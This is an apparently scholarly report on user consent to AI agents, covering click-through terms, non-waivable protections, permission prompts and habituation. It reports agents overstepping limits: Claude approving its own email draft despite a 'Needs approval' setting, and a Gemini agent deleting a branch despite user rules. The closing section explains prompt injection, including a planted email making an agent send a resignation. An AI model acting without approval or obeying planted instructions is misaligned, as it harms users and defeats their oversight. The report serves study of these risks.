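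### Legal and technical floors

A legal floor determines who pays after harm has occurred, and it helps only people who make a claim, which many don't. In experiments by the legal scholar Meirav Furth-Matzkin, tenants whose leases contained unenforceable clauses were much more likely to pay for things that the landlord was legally responsible for. A traveller who reads that she is responsible for everything her agent does may never contact a lawyer.

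A technical floor prevents the harmful act, or at least makes the user's approval insufficient to trigger it. US safety rules require the blade of a walk-behind lawnmower to stop within three seconds when the user lets go of the handle, and a buyer can't opt out. An agent could have similar limits. It might move deleted files to a folder that it can't empty for thirty days, even if the user approves permanent deletion, or refuse to enter a stored password on any site except the site the password was saved for. These limits would work even if the user approved a request without reading it.

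Banks can also use technical limits to set minimum protections. Albu reports that Citi customers can still give some outside providers read-only access to their accounts. An agent connected that way could check the traveller's balance but could not pay anyone, even if it followed a hidden instruction to do so. The broker Robinhood keeps an agent's money in a separate account with hard spending limits and a one-tap shutoff, according to the technology blog XOOMAR. This limits how much customers can lose, but under the terms they still assume "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent".

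Technical floors, however, can also block legitimate actions, such as permanently deleting files before selling a laptop. A vendor can also remove a floor in the next update, so users can rely on it only if a law or an enforceable promise keeps it in place.

### Paternalism, cost and who decides

The oldest objection to protections that cannot be waived is that they treat adults like children. In *Harm to Self* (1986), the philosopher Joel Feinberg defended only what he called soft paternalism, which lets the state stop a person from harming herself if her choice is not substantially voluntary, or briefly, to find out whether it is. In John Stuart Mill's example, a bystander may stop a man from crossing an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because he presumably doesn't want to fall into the river. Feinberg also required a choice to be more voluntary when the possible harm was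 graver or harder to reverse.

Soft paternalism supports protecting the traveller, who knows little about prompt injection, but not overriding a security researcher who understands the attack and wants to take the risk. Sarah Conly goes further in *Against Autonomy* (2013), arguing that governments may ban choices that defeat people's own long-term goals, as long as the ban works, its benefits outweigh its drawbacks and no gentler measure would do as well. She would ban cigarettes on these grounds. Her argument could justify a protection that even experts can't waive, but only if waiving it usually worked against their own goals, which seems unlikely for someone testing an agent on a spare computer.

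Seana Shiffrin offers a reply that does not rely on paternalism. In a 2000 article on unconscionability, she argued that a court may refuse to enforce a harsh term because it does not want to help one person exploit another, regardless of whether the refusal is good for the person who signed. This is a good defence of legal floors, which leave the traveller free to use any agent she likes and restrict only what the vendor can demand from her afterwards. It works less well for technical floors because they restrict what the traveller herself can do.

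Critics also object that users would pay for the floor through higher prices. If a protection adds $5 to a subscription and the user values it at $3, it leaves her worse off. Some users might also take less care because somebody else would pay. Defenders can reply in part that the cost depends on the floor's design. It can cap compensation, as the British refunds do, and exclude losses from the user's own gross carelessness. The vendor in the earlier example could prevent most unwanted purchases for 20 cents per user. But a floor that made vendors pay for every disappointing hotel would be expensive, and few people would want to buy that much insurance.

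Skilled users have a stronger complaint, since they would lose abilities they can use safely. European investment law offers a compromise by letting an ordinary investor ask a firm to treat her as a professional and give up some protections. The firm must assess her expertise, she must meet two of three tests based on her trading record, wealth and work experience, and she must confirm in a separate document that she understands what she is losing. An agent vendor could similarly let a user turn off the thirty-day deletion folder once she showed that she had a working backup. She could not turn off a protection for other people, such as a block on sending their data to strangers, because she cannot accept that risk on their behalf.

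Deciding who would set the floor is harder. Banks say they are protecting customers from rogue agents, but agents could also cost banks money by moving customers' idle cash to accounts that pay more interest. Albu cites an estimate that paying 3% on their non-interest-bearing deposits would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year, almost half their combined earnings. A floor that banks designed might mainly protect those deposits. Legislators have less of a conflict of interest, but they are slow, and rules they write for today's agents may suit next year's badly.

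Liability rules reduce this problem because lawmakers don't need to know how to make agents safe. They only need to decide which losses the vendor pays for, and the vendor can then look for the cheapest way to prevent them. Technical floors require more knowledge, so it makes sense to limit them to a few acts that are hard to reverse, such as destroying the only copy of a file. Users could choose their own settings for the rest.

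## Whether people read and understand click-through agreements

The law usually binds people to terms they have not read, but their consent means more if they know what they are agreeing to. Someone who clicks "I agree" without knowing the terms may not have opened them, may have opened them without reading them, or may have read them without understanding them. Researchers have measured all three problems, and fixing one does not necessarily fix the others. For example, a vendor can show its terms on the sign-up screen so that nobody has to open them, but most people will still scroll past.

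### Opening and reading the terms

The best evidence on how often people open licence agreements comes from *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014), which followed 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 online software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence, and most of those read only a small part of it.

An earlier version of the study, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), covered 66 companies and describes the method in detail. A research firm recruited American households that let it record every web page they visited and how long they stayed. Bakos and colleagues counted a visitor as a shopper if she viewed at least two pages of a company's site, and as a reader if she spent more than one second on the licence page, which is a generous threshold. Using stricter definitions of a shopper, including one that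 required starting the checkout process, barely changed the result.

These figures do not directly describe clickwrap, because the 2009 study left out companies that made customers click "I agree" at checkout. But Marotta-Wurgler, in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (2012), found that displaying a licence more prominently had little effect on how many people read it. Ayres and Schwartz, in *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* (2014), cite her finding that clickwrap raised readership by only 0.36%. The Behavioural Insights Team, which ran six experiments on online terms for the British government, cites estimates of the share of people who open such terms that range from under 1% to roughly 20%.

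In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) measured whether people read agreements as well as whether they opened them. They asked 543 students to sign up for NameDrop, a fictitious social network. The students could skip the privacy policy, but they all had to go through a page containing the terms of service. In *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) repeated the exercise with 500 Americans aged 50 and over, an age group that tends to tell pollsters it cares about online privacy.

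| | Students | Adults aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Joined without opening the privacy policy | 74% | 77.6% |
| Average time on the privacy policy, among those who opened it | 73 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Time needed to read the privacy policy | About 30 minutes | 26–44 minutes |
| Average time on the terms of service | 51 seconds | 81 seconds |
| Time needed to read the terms of service | About 16 minutes | 16–27 minutes |
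| Accepted the terms of service | 93% | 83.4% |

A few slow readers raise these averages. Half of the students spent 14 seconds or less on the terms of service, and half of the older adults spent 32 seconds or less.

The students' terms of service also demanded their first-born child as payment, and the older adults' version demanded a kidney. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch report that 98% of the students missed the planted clauses, and only four of the older adults mentioned the kidney when asked about their concerns. These figures may overstate how many people missed the clauses, because someone might notice an absurd clause, take it for a joke and say nothing. Eighty-three of the older adults refused the terms, though many of them may have had reasons other than the kidney clause.

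Surveys that ask people whether they read click-through agreements are a poor guide to whether they do. In one survey, older adults claimed to have spent more than 16 minutes reading Facebook's privacy policy when they joined.

People are more likely to look at a short policy shown on the screen than one behind a link. In an experiment by Steinfeld that Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe, almost 80% of the people given a link agreed to the policy without opening it. Those shown the 451-word policy on the screen looked at it for close to a minute, about half the time they would have needed to read it.

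### Understanding the terms

People who read for longer do not necessarily understand more. In *Blind Consent?* (Plaut and Bartlett, 2011), 240 students registered with an invented music website. Some saw full terms almost identical to those of iTunes, and others saw a bullet-point summary. Some students first saw a note giving them a reason to read. When the note said the terms differed from other companies', students spent about a minute longer on the full version but hardly did better in a quiz afterwards.

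Students who saw the summary averaged 69.3% on the quiz, against 57.2% for those who saw the full terms. Guessing would have earned about 43%, so the summary nearly doubled the margin over chance. Students who saw it still got almost a third of the questions wrong.

A newer experiment produced lower scores. Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, showed 293 parents the privacy policy of a children's learning app in one of six designs, all of which required scrolling to the end. The median parent shown plain text took ten seconds, and 17.4% of that group passed a quiz by answering at least five of six questions correctly. The most successful design added seven illustrated slides explaining the main terms, and 41.7% of parents who saw them passed. Each of these two groups had fewer than 50 parents, and the difference between them was not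 statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Parents in the slide group who failed could look at the slides again and retake the quiz. After both attempts, 26 of the 48 had passed. The quiz tested memory as well as understanding, since nobody could look back at the policy while answering. Even so, a vendor that required customers to pass such a quiz might have to turn away almost half of them.

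Parents were also overconfident. In the plain-text group, 81.5% said they understood the terms, although seeing the correct quiz answers first may have raised that figure.

In the three designs that let parents consent regardless of their quiz score, 31 of the 32 who passed agreed to the policy, as did 107 of the 110 who failed. If people who understand the terms make the same choice as people who don't, informing them seems to achieve little. But the parents were only imagining that their child wanted the app, and the policy may have contained nothing worth refusing.

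An experiment that only lets people accept or reject a contract can also miss the effects that matter most for agents. Plaut and Bartlett let some students pay to change some of the terms. None of those students rejected the contract, but nine changed it, five of them to stop the site from sharing their information. Similarly, a traveller who understood that an agent might buy things by mistake would probably still use it, but with a spending cap. Among the students who could not change the terms, 13 rejected them, including ten who had seen the summary. The numbers are small, but a readable contract seems to change some decisions.

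Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, are more pessimistic. They tested both privacy notices that followed recommended practice and boxes warning of the least expected terms, and concluded that "none of the simplification techniques help inform respondents or affect their behavior" (quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, 2016). Ben-Shahar had already written a book attacking disclosure, and the two worried that readers would distrust a result the researchers had expected, so they circulated a draft of the paper before collecting any data (University of Chicago Law School, *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*).

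### The terms of AI services

None of these experiments used the terms of an AI product, but even people who study such terms for a living find them difficult. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) analysed the terms of six AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as they stood in November 2025. A different pair of annotators worked on each service, using a shared guide to answer the same 59 questions. In 86 cases, about a quarter of them, one annotator missed or misread something or the two gave different answers. Microsoft's Copilot accounted for 24 of these cases and Mistral's Le Chat for only two. Clearer drafting may explain the gap, but so could differences between the annotators.

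Even users who read and understood all the terms would have learned little about what the services do. Pandit and colleagues found that none of the six companies' terms described specific features or gave any assurance of accuracy, and that all six could change the service without notice. The newer clauses on agents also leave out this kind of information, making users responsible for an agent's actions without describing what those actions are likely to be.

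She would also have to keep up with changes to the terms. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) suggests that users probably don't read updates either, though this is an inference from older research on terms.

AI could do some of the reading for users. *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way* (Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann, 2025) reports a test of a browser extension that uses a language model to assess a site's privacy policy and answer questions about it. The 22 participants became more aware of privacy but had trouble trusting the tool. Users would have another reason for doubt if they asked an agent to explain its own vendor's terms.

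### The informed minority

Some economists think it doesn't matter that most people skip the terms, as long as enough people read them. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde developed this idea, the informed-minority hypothesis, in 1979. A seller usually can't tell which customers read the terms, so it offers everyone the same ones. If harsh terms would drive away enough readers, a seller in a competitive market will offer good terms, and customers who never read them will benefit too. Judge Easterbrook relied on similar reasoning in ProCD when he wrote that competition among vendors protects consumers.

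The informed-minority hypothesis holds only if a fairly large minority of buyers is informed. In one of Schwartz and Wilde's numerical examples, a third of buyers had to be informed for the market to work, but Bakos and colleagues found that 0.1–0.2% of shoppers opened the licence. They also estimated that adding one term that favours buyers, a promise of maintenance and support, would cost a seller more than losing every shopper who read the licence.

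The arithmetic would be similar for an agent. Suppose a vendor has a million subscribers paying $20 a month, and 2,000 of them read the terms. If a harsh clause drove all 2,000 away, the vendor would lose $40,000 a month, or four cents per subscriber. It would still keep the clause if removing the clause cost more than that.

This does not prove that the terms will be bad, because a company may also worry about its reputation. In earlier work, Marotta-Wurgler examined 647 software licences and found almost all harsher than the law's default rules, but not all as harsh as the law allowed. Plaut and Bartlett recount how Facebook changed its terms to keep its rights over content that users had deleted. Hardly anyone noticed until a consumer blog publicised the change. More than 38,000 users then joined a group protesting against it. Such publicity probably works better against a startling new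 clause than against a liability cap like every competitor's.

### Warning only of surprises

Schwartz and Ian Ayres later proposed a different solution. They would stop trying to make people read whole contracts, because customers already know many terms from experience, friends and reviews. For example, a car buyer knows that the warranty will run out. They argue that lawmakers should focus instead on "term optimism", when customers expect better terms than the contract contains.

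Their scheme would require large sellers to survey customers regularly about what they think the contract says. A term at least as good as the median customer expected would be enforceable even if the seller buried it. A worse term would be enforceable only if the seller put it in a warning box with a standard border designed by the government. Sellers would have to list the terms in the box in order of importance to customers and leave out anything customers already expected. When Ayres and Schwartz tried the survey on Facebook's terms, users judged many of them correctly but were too optimistic about a few.

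An agent vendor would have to ask its users who they think pays when the agent buys something nobody requested. If most expected the vendor to pay, a clause making users pay would have to appear in the warning box. Such a survey would help the contract view, because Barnett and Llewellyn both exclude terms that a reasonable customer would not expect, and the survey could identify those terms.

The scheme has two weaknesses when applied to agents. Ben-Shahar and Chilton found that warning boxes did not inform people or change their behavior, although the proposal might still lead some sellers to drop a term they would be embarrassed to put in a box. Users' expectations can also fall. If users learned from news stories that vendors never pay for agents' mistakes, the clause would no longer surprise them, and vendors could move it back into the small print.

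### The case against mandated disclosure

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argue that laws requiring companies to inform people chronically fail, and that better drafting won't fix them. They imagine a man, Chris Consumer, who reads every disclosure he encounters, including the warnings on his vitamins and toaster cord, website terms, a parcel company's small print and a two-page form about a flu shot. That evening he is still reading the terms of a gift registry and an airline, and he misses the first half of a football game. Each disclosure might be worth reading if it were the only one, but nobody has time to read them all.

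Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that simpler wording helps less than people hope, because complicated matters need either technical words or many plain ones. One attempt to simplify the warning that American police give to suspects produced a 32-word sentence. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also think disclosure does harm by driving out better regulation. Ben-Shahar writes in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

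The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replies that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach by ignoring many situations in which disclosure seems to work. One occurs in Chris's own day, when the garage phones to tell him what his repair will cost. He understands and wants this information, which concerns his own car and reaches him when he has to decide. A warning about accidental purchases would have the same advantages if it appeared when the traveller connected her card rather than in the terms of service.

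### Why people skip the terms

Plaut and Bartlett also asked 182 students why they didn't read online agreements. The most common answers were that the agreements were too long and were all the same. Many students also said they had no choice but to accept. Students who disliked mental effort were no less likely than others to read the agreements, so laziness is probably not the main explanation.

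Skipping the terms may well be sensible, since reading them takes time and does not by itself prevent an unwanted purchase. But skipping them is still a decision, so a defender of click-through agreements can argue that the user chose to accept whatever the terms contained.

But some people who skip the terms have false beliefs about them. 61% of the students said no when asked whether such agreements let the company collect and share users' information, although many agreements do. A false belief about the terms undermines consent more than knowing that one hasn't read them.

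All of this research concerns software licences and personal data, not software that people authorised to act for them. People might read more carefully before giving an agent their bank card, or they might trust a well-known AI company and read even less. Bakos and colleagues found that shoppers were somewhat more likely to open the licences of small companies and of free software, which suggests that people are more likely to look when they are suspicious. Whether users pay more attention to the permission prompts that appear while an agent works is a separate question.

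### How the four views fare

People who think a click is enough can no longer rely on their most attractive economic argument, that careful readers would protect everyone else. They also can't treat the click as evidence that the traveller knew about any particular clause. They can still use Barnett's envelope analogy, since he never claimed that people know what is inside, and they can still argue that businesses need predictable rules.

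People who think users must be told the material risks can no longer treat a link to a long document as enough. The experiments modestly support short summaries, but nobody has shown that these would lead agent users to choose safer settings. The evidence has little bearing on the view that people can consent to unforeseeable risks under protective institutions. That view requires users to know who oversees the agent and within what limits, and none of these studies asked people about anything similar.

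The case is strongest for protections that users can't waive, because they work even for people who read nothing. They may also help after something has gone wrong. *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) reports four studies in which clauses people had ignored when signing still hurt them once they discovered that the seller had deceived them. But we can't tell which protections are worth their cost just from knowing that people don't read the terms. If most users skip the terms because the terms rarely harm them, some protections would cost more than they save.

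## What users understand when they give an agent permission

Unlike an agent's terms of service, a permission prompt is short, concerns the user's own files or money, and appears when she has to decide. Skipping the terms would matter less if users understood these prompts and the autonomy settings that control when they appear. Researchers have begun to test whether users understand them. Much of the evidence comes from programmers, whose coding agents request permission many times a day.

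### Vague fears and false confidence

Peng and Li (2026), in *What Did It Actually Do?*, interviewed 16 people about OpenClaw, an agent that runs programs, manages files and browses the web on the user's own computer. Some were experienced developers, and others would have needed help to install it. Users extend OpenClaw with "skills", add-ons that can contain written instructions, programs or both. Twelve of the 16 knew a skill might be dangerous but couldn't clearly say what one could do. One didn't know whether to imagine "an extension, a script, or just a smarter prompt", a difference that matters because a script runs whatever its author put in it.

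Participants were equally unclear about what the agent could reach. They thought of documents but overlooked saved browser passwords, system settings and programs running in the background. One had assumed the agent would keep stopping to ask, and realised only during the interview that it might carry on through many steps after the first instruction. A user who expects the agent to keep asking misunderstands what she has authorised.

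They were also unsure what would remain if they removed the agent. Uninstalling the main program might leave behind altered settings, a file of passwords or other software it had installed. A user can't be sure she has withdrawn her consent if she doesn't know whether the agent is gone.

Fourteen of the 16 had come to such agents because of urgency, pressure or other people's influence. "I did not start from asking whether it was safe," said one, who feared being left behind. Their consent could still be voluntary in Faden and Beauchamp's sense, because fear of falling behind is not control by another person, but that fear helps explain why few of them looked closely. Some would have asked a friend or paid someone to set the agent up. The installer would then see the permission screens, leaving the user with settings she had not chosen.

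Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common these confusions are. *Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 115 software practitioners, who were far more confident, with 73% saying they fully understood how their agents behaved. Yet 62.6% sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed to be doing. In interviews before the survey, almost half of 18 practitioners described their understanding as partial or absent. The interviewees' confidence was mostly about what they could see, such as changed files, and they were less sure how an agent decided when to ask for permission.

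Their answers about attention are also somewhat inconsistent. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 70.1% said they paid close attention to them, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. A third said they skimmed the requests, and a fifth said they approved them by default. Programmers probably overstate how carefully they read prompts, as other people do with terms of service.

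### What a setting really covers

Some users study their agent's settings and still can't tell what they permit. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) uses public bug reports about three coding agents to reconstruct 30 cases in which the agent or its controls did something the user had not expected. Only three involved a control that failed even though the user had understood it correctly. In one of these, a user of Google's Gemini CLI wrote rules forbidding the agent to delete a branch, which is a separate line of work within a project. The program listed the rules as active but did not apply them to the type of command the agent used, and the agent deleted a branch twice.

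In 17 of the 30 cases, the control worked as its designers intended, but the user could not see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. One person had put safety rules in a project folder, as Claude Code's documentation allows. The rules loaded only when the agent opened a file with one specific tool. The agent edited files another way, so the rules never loaded, and a corrupted file reached the backups before anybody noticed. The cases show how a careful user can be wrong about what she has permitted, but Yan chose well-documented ones, so the counts don't measure how often such failures happen.

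Part of the trouble is that users don't distinguish between instructions to an agent and limits enforced outside it. If the traveller types "don't spend more than $1,200", the model may or may not comply, but if she gives the agent a prepaid card with $1,200 on it, the card enforces the limit.

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Four of the five behaved in ways that could easily surprise a user.

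| Product | What a user might assume | What Michael and Roesner found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Needs approval" means that it always asks | It sometimes approved an action itself, without telling the user |
| Claude Cowork | She can withdraw its access to a folder | Old sessions kept the access, and the app had no way to revoke it |
| ChatGPT agent mode | It needs the same permissions as ordinary ChatGPT | It had no permission settings for its remote browser, and opened Gmail without asking |
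| Codex | She can turn on automated review for one tool | Automated review applied to every tool in the session |

Claude gave itself approval to create an email draft. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. When they asked Claude why it had not sought approval, it said it had inferred permission from their request. A draft does little harm, and most people who had asked for an email would have approved one. But users who chose "Needs approval" had consented to an agent that would ask them first, and no setting short of blocking the tool guaranteed that Claude would never act without asking.

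The researchers conclude that commercial agents tend towards two extremes, either prompting users constantly or using an AI reviewer that users can barely inspect or control. The fifth product, ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, asked about every action that had a permission attached, and they found no way to approve anything in advance. None of the 21 academic proposals combined little effort for the user, precisely defined rules and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI model's judgement. Only six clearly let people change or revoke a permission later.

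### Habituation and the planted command

People respond less and less to something they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. In brain scans by Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues (2015), activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw the same security warning. Permission prompts make this worse because refusing one holds up the work.

Suppose one permission prompt in a thousand is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read properly. A careful user would spend nearly three hours reading to catch one dangerous request. A user who approved everything would be right 99.9% of the time and might not find out about the one mistake until much later. Users learn from the harmless prompts, correctly, that the next one is almost certainly harmless too, so they get into the habit of approving every prompt, including the rare dangerous one.

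In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 33.6% of practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" as the requests kept looking alike. Another complained that reading the requests defeated the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in its coding agent. Most of the requests are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The company therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the company changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous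 command. Approving it did nothing harmful.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the commands. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. The automated check in Claude Code's automatic mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%) and did equally well regardless of session length.

The check blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and people refused six that the check had allowed. Another 110 got past both. If Anthropic had required every command to pass the check and then a person, the two together would have stopped 943. Adding the person would have raised the share of commands stopped by only about half a percentage point.

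The experiment shows that people can approve an obviously dangerous command when it arrives among routine ones, but not how often they would do so on their own computers. The testers had no files of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage. People working on their own projects have more at stake, but they also have deadlines and have spent months clicking "allow". Each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures in the fall from 17% to 5% come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to make the automated check the default.

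Its evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so other differences between the groups could explain some of the gap.

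Users can read a permission prompt carefully and still not know what they are permitting. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file setup.py contains.

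Many users approve whole classes of commands in advance. Anthropic found in June 2026 that about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that does this. Many of those rules let the agent run any Python program, which in practice allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off altogether.

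### Yan's test of standing rules

If people approve too readily in the middle of a task, setting standing rules beforehand, when they are calm and nothing is waiting, might help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this idea on 113 Americans who did not work in software. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned errands, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, including buying a $25 lounge pass, reading the user's private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

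Participants in one group approved or refused each action themselves. In the second group, an AI model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant. Participants in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approving each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
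|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts that participants approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent deciding, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action, with a wide margin of error (about 8 to 32 points). People with standing rules also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The necessary errands mostly got done in all three groups. Standing rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time.

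The rules had little effect because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 overreach actions that the third group faced, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. Approvals at prompts therefore accounted for 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

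Choosing "ask" postpones the decision to a moment when people tend to say yes, so it is less cautious than it looks. It was still sometimes reasonable, since a "never" rule for spending would have blocked the airport ride along with the lounge pass. That doesn't explain the choices about private information, where both actions were overreach and a "never" rule would have blocked nothing useful. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" there, though they couldn't have known in advance what the assistant would try to read.

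It is unclear why this group approved so many requests. People with "never" rules saw fewer prompts, which left more permissive people to answer them, and this may partly explain the approvals. But it can't explain the lower overall blocking rate, which counts the actions that "never" rules stopped. Writing a rule may have made participants feel they had already dealt with the danger. Yan also added people to this group after random assignment ended, but the result was similar, at 25 points, among those recruited before then.

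Some approvals in the experiment were valid consent. All 31 people in the rules group who saw a request to phone the airport and confirm the flight approved it, and they may well have thought it a good idea. When an agent proposes something new and the user knowingly accepts, she has authorised it. Other approvals are harder to explain this way. Before the simulated day began, participants said which of several similar actions an assistant should never take on its own initiative. The rules group later received 56 requests to overreach in ways they had ruled out, and approved 24 of them. They might have changed their minds once they saw the details, or cared less because the money and messages were imaginary.

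Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, including those who had let most of the overreach through. A vendor therefore can't show that its permission system works by asking customers whether they feel in control. The automated review flagged all seven overreach actions but left the decision to the participants, who approved almost half of them, whereas Anthropic's check blocks the action itself.

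### Predicting what a user would say

An agent could avoid most permission prompts if it could predict the user's answers. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* describes a study in which Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people to train an imaginary assistant to share their data with other services. Participants could allow or deny each request, either once or permanently. The researchers then built a model to predict each person's permanent choices from their earlier answers and those of similar people.

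The model correctly predicted users' data-sharing choices 85.1% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 94.4% when it was limited to its most confident predictions, but these covered just a quarter of the requests. The baseline for comparison is high, because 69% of the lasting choices were "always share" and a program that always said yes would have matched them. Without a record of the user's earlier answers, the model was right only 66.9% of the time. Its mistakes matter more than its average accuracy. In about 15% of the cases where someone had said "never share", the model predicted that she would share, and it would have given away data she had expressly refused to release.

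The study also gives reason to doubt the participants' answers. Some requests included data the task did not need, and no participant made the right choice about every item. When people wrongly believed unneeded data was necessary, they shared it 78.2% of the time. They were more careful with sensitive information and withheld their Social Security numbers in 46.3% of the cases where the task required them. A model trained on these decisions would learn people's misunderstandings along with their preferences.

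Fatigue also makes approvals a poor guide to what users want. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, so a predictor that always answered "allow" would match their decisions 97% of the time, but it would be copying a habit. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns designers not to treat repeated approval as evidence that a user wants the system to keep approving actions for her. Even if a system correctly predicts that she would probably authorise an action, she has not consented to it.

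### Consent to convenience

Perhaps users understand the trade-off and prefer convenience. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, some people accept the risk of switching off all prompts because they would otherwise face hundreds in a session. Most practitioners say they look harder at requests to change or delete files, and Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans their agents propose, so they can refuse. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers also use controls other than prompts: they set limits in advance, plan the work with the agent and review it afterwards. If so, someone who approves without looking resembles the man with Barnett's sealed envelope.

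But that man knows the envelope is sealed, while many agent users seem not to know how little they know. The OpenClaw user who expected constant questions thought the agent would provide both safety and convenience, so this user had not traded one for the other. A small preliminary study in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that people could describe paying less attention to their agents but might not notice it as it happened. Users who think they are still watching closely have not knowingly given up that safeguard.

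Both readings can be right, because they describe different decisions. A programmer who turns off every prompt on a spare computer with nothing valuable on it knows roughly the worst that could happen, so her choice of setting can be informed consent even though she never reads another request. The traveller who clicks "allow" on her forty-first prompt may only want to dismiss it, which is hardly an authorisation by Faden and Beauchamp's standard. Yet the vendor's records would look like stronger evidence of consent in the traveller's case, because she approved forty-one requests and the programmer approved none.

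Courts and banks should therefore be wary of treating a log of approvals as proof that a user agreed to what happened. An approval is better evidence if the user saw only a few prompts and this one described what the action would do and concerned something she would expect to check, such as a payment. The user's choice of permission setting is usually better evidence of consent than her approvals, provided that she knew what the setting allowed, which is doubtful for many of the people in these studies.

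Better records could help users choose their settings. Peng and Li found that people wanted to know afterwards what an agent had touched, what it had changed and what was still there, not just to get more warnings. They designed a screen that showed this and tested it with 12 people. Participants answered 84.7% of questions about an agent's actions correctly with the new screen, compared with 61.3% with an ordinary summary and a simple log. They also spotted an average of 3.8 of five risky actions with the new screen, up from 2.1. The test was small and used prepared scenarios. Such a record can't turn an earlier careless click into consent, but a traveller who saw that her agent had read three years of email to find one invitation could decide whether to give it access to her inbox again.

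## Whether warnings about prompt injection can support consent

A record of what an agent did comes too late if the agent has already forwarded a client's letters to a stranger. Vendors therefore warn users in advance, most of all about prompt injection. They also admit that they can't eliminate it, so anyone who consents to this risk has to rely on a warning.

Prompt injection is possible because an agent's model receives the user's request and the text of every page it opens as one stream of words, and has to identify which words are instructions. It usually does this correctly. But anyone can write a web page or send an email, and the model sometimes follows instructions planted in them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but an email planted in the inbox caused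 the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

Vendors train their models to ignore planted instructions, scan incoming pages for them, and check the agent's actions before allowing them. Most of these defences rely on an AI model's judgement, which can be wrong, and attackers adapt once a defence starts to work. OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams aimed at people and thought it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". An agent that read nothing unfamiliar would avoid the risk, but it couldn't do tasks that require reading new pages, such as shopping for flights.

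### What the vendors tell users

Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, a help page for its browser agent, warns that "The risk is not zero" and is unusual in giving a figure. OpenAI spreads its warnings over several pages. *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says safeguards "do not eliminate every risk", and *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* advises people to treat website content as untrusted. Google gives the most concrete examples, such as an agent posting private information from a user's emails on a public website.

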